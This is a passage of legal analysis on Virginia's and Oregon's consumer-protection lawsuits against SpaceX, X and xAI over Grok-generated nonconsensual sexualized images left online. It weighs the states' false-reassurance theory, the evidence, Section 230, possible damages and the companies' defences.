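Blair and Lewis reported that Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November under its consumer protection law, and that Oregon filed a similar suit in coordination with Virginia. The states use images that stayed online differently from St. Clair. Virginia's main complaint is that the companies misled people about safety. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) refers to X's "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe on the platform".

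Under that theory, leaving an image up helps show that a public promise was untrue. Virginia does not have to prove that X owed a particular woman a duty to delete a particular picture. This may also reduce the Section 230 problem, since a company's statements about its safeguards are its own words. The companies could still argue that the state is trying to punish them indirectly for what users posted.

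Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure for sexualised images of children still visible on X. Willis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*, adds that people could still use separate web addresses to open some images that X had marked as removed. If that is right, X's record of a removal would not prove that the image was gone.

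The finding is limited evidence that X ignored complaints, because researchers picked out the images and the figure does not show how many of the people depicted had asked X to remove them. St. Clair's reports and the email she describes would be more direct evidence, if she can produce them.

Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, as well as relief for users and victims. 10,000 violations would therefore cost at most $25 million, so how violations are counted matters as much here as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, emphasizes design more, and said the companies considered the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug".

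The companies say that users deliberately broke the rules and that they acted promptly to tighten safeguards. This response mostly addresses how the images came to exist, and it may reduce the companies' blame for the first pictures. But it does not explain why X would leave a picture online after someone had reported it. The states can also test a promise to act promptly against X's own records.
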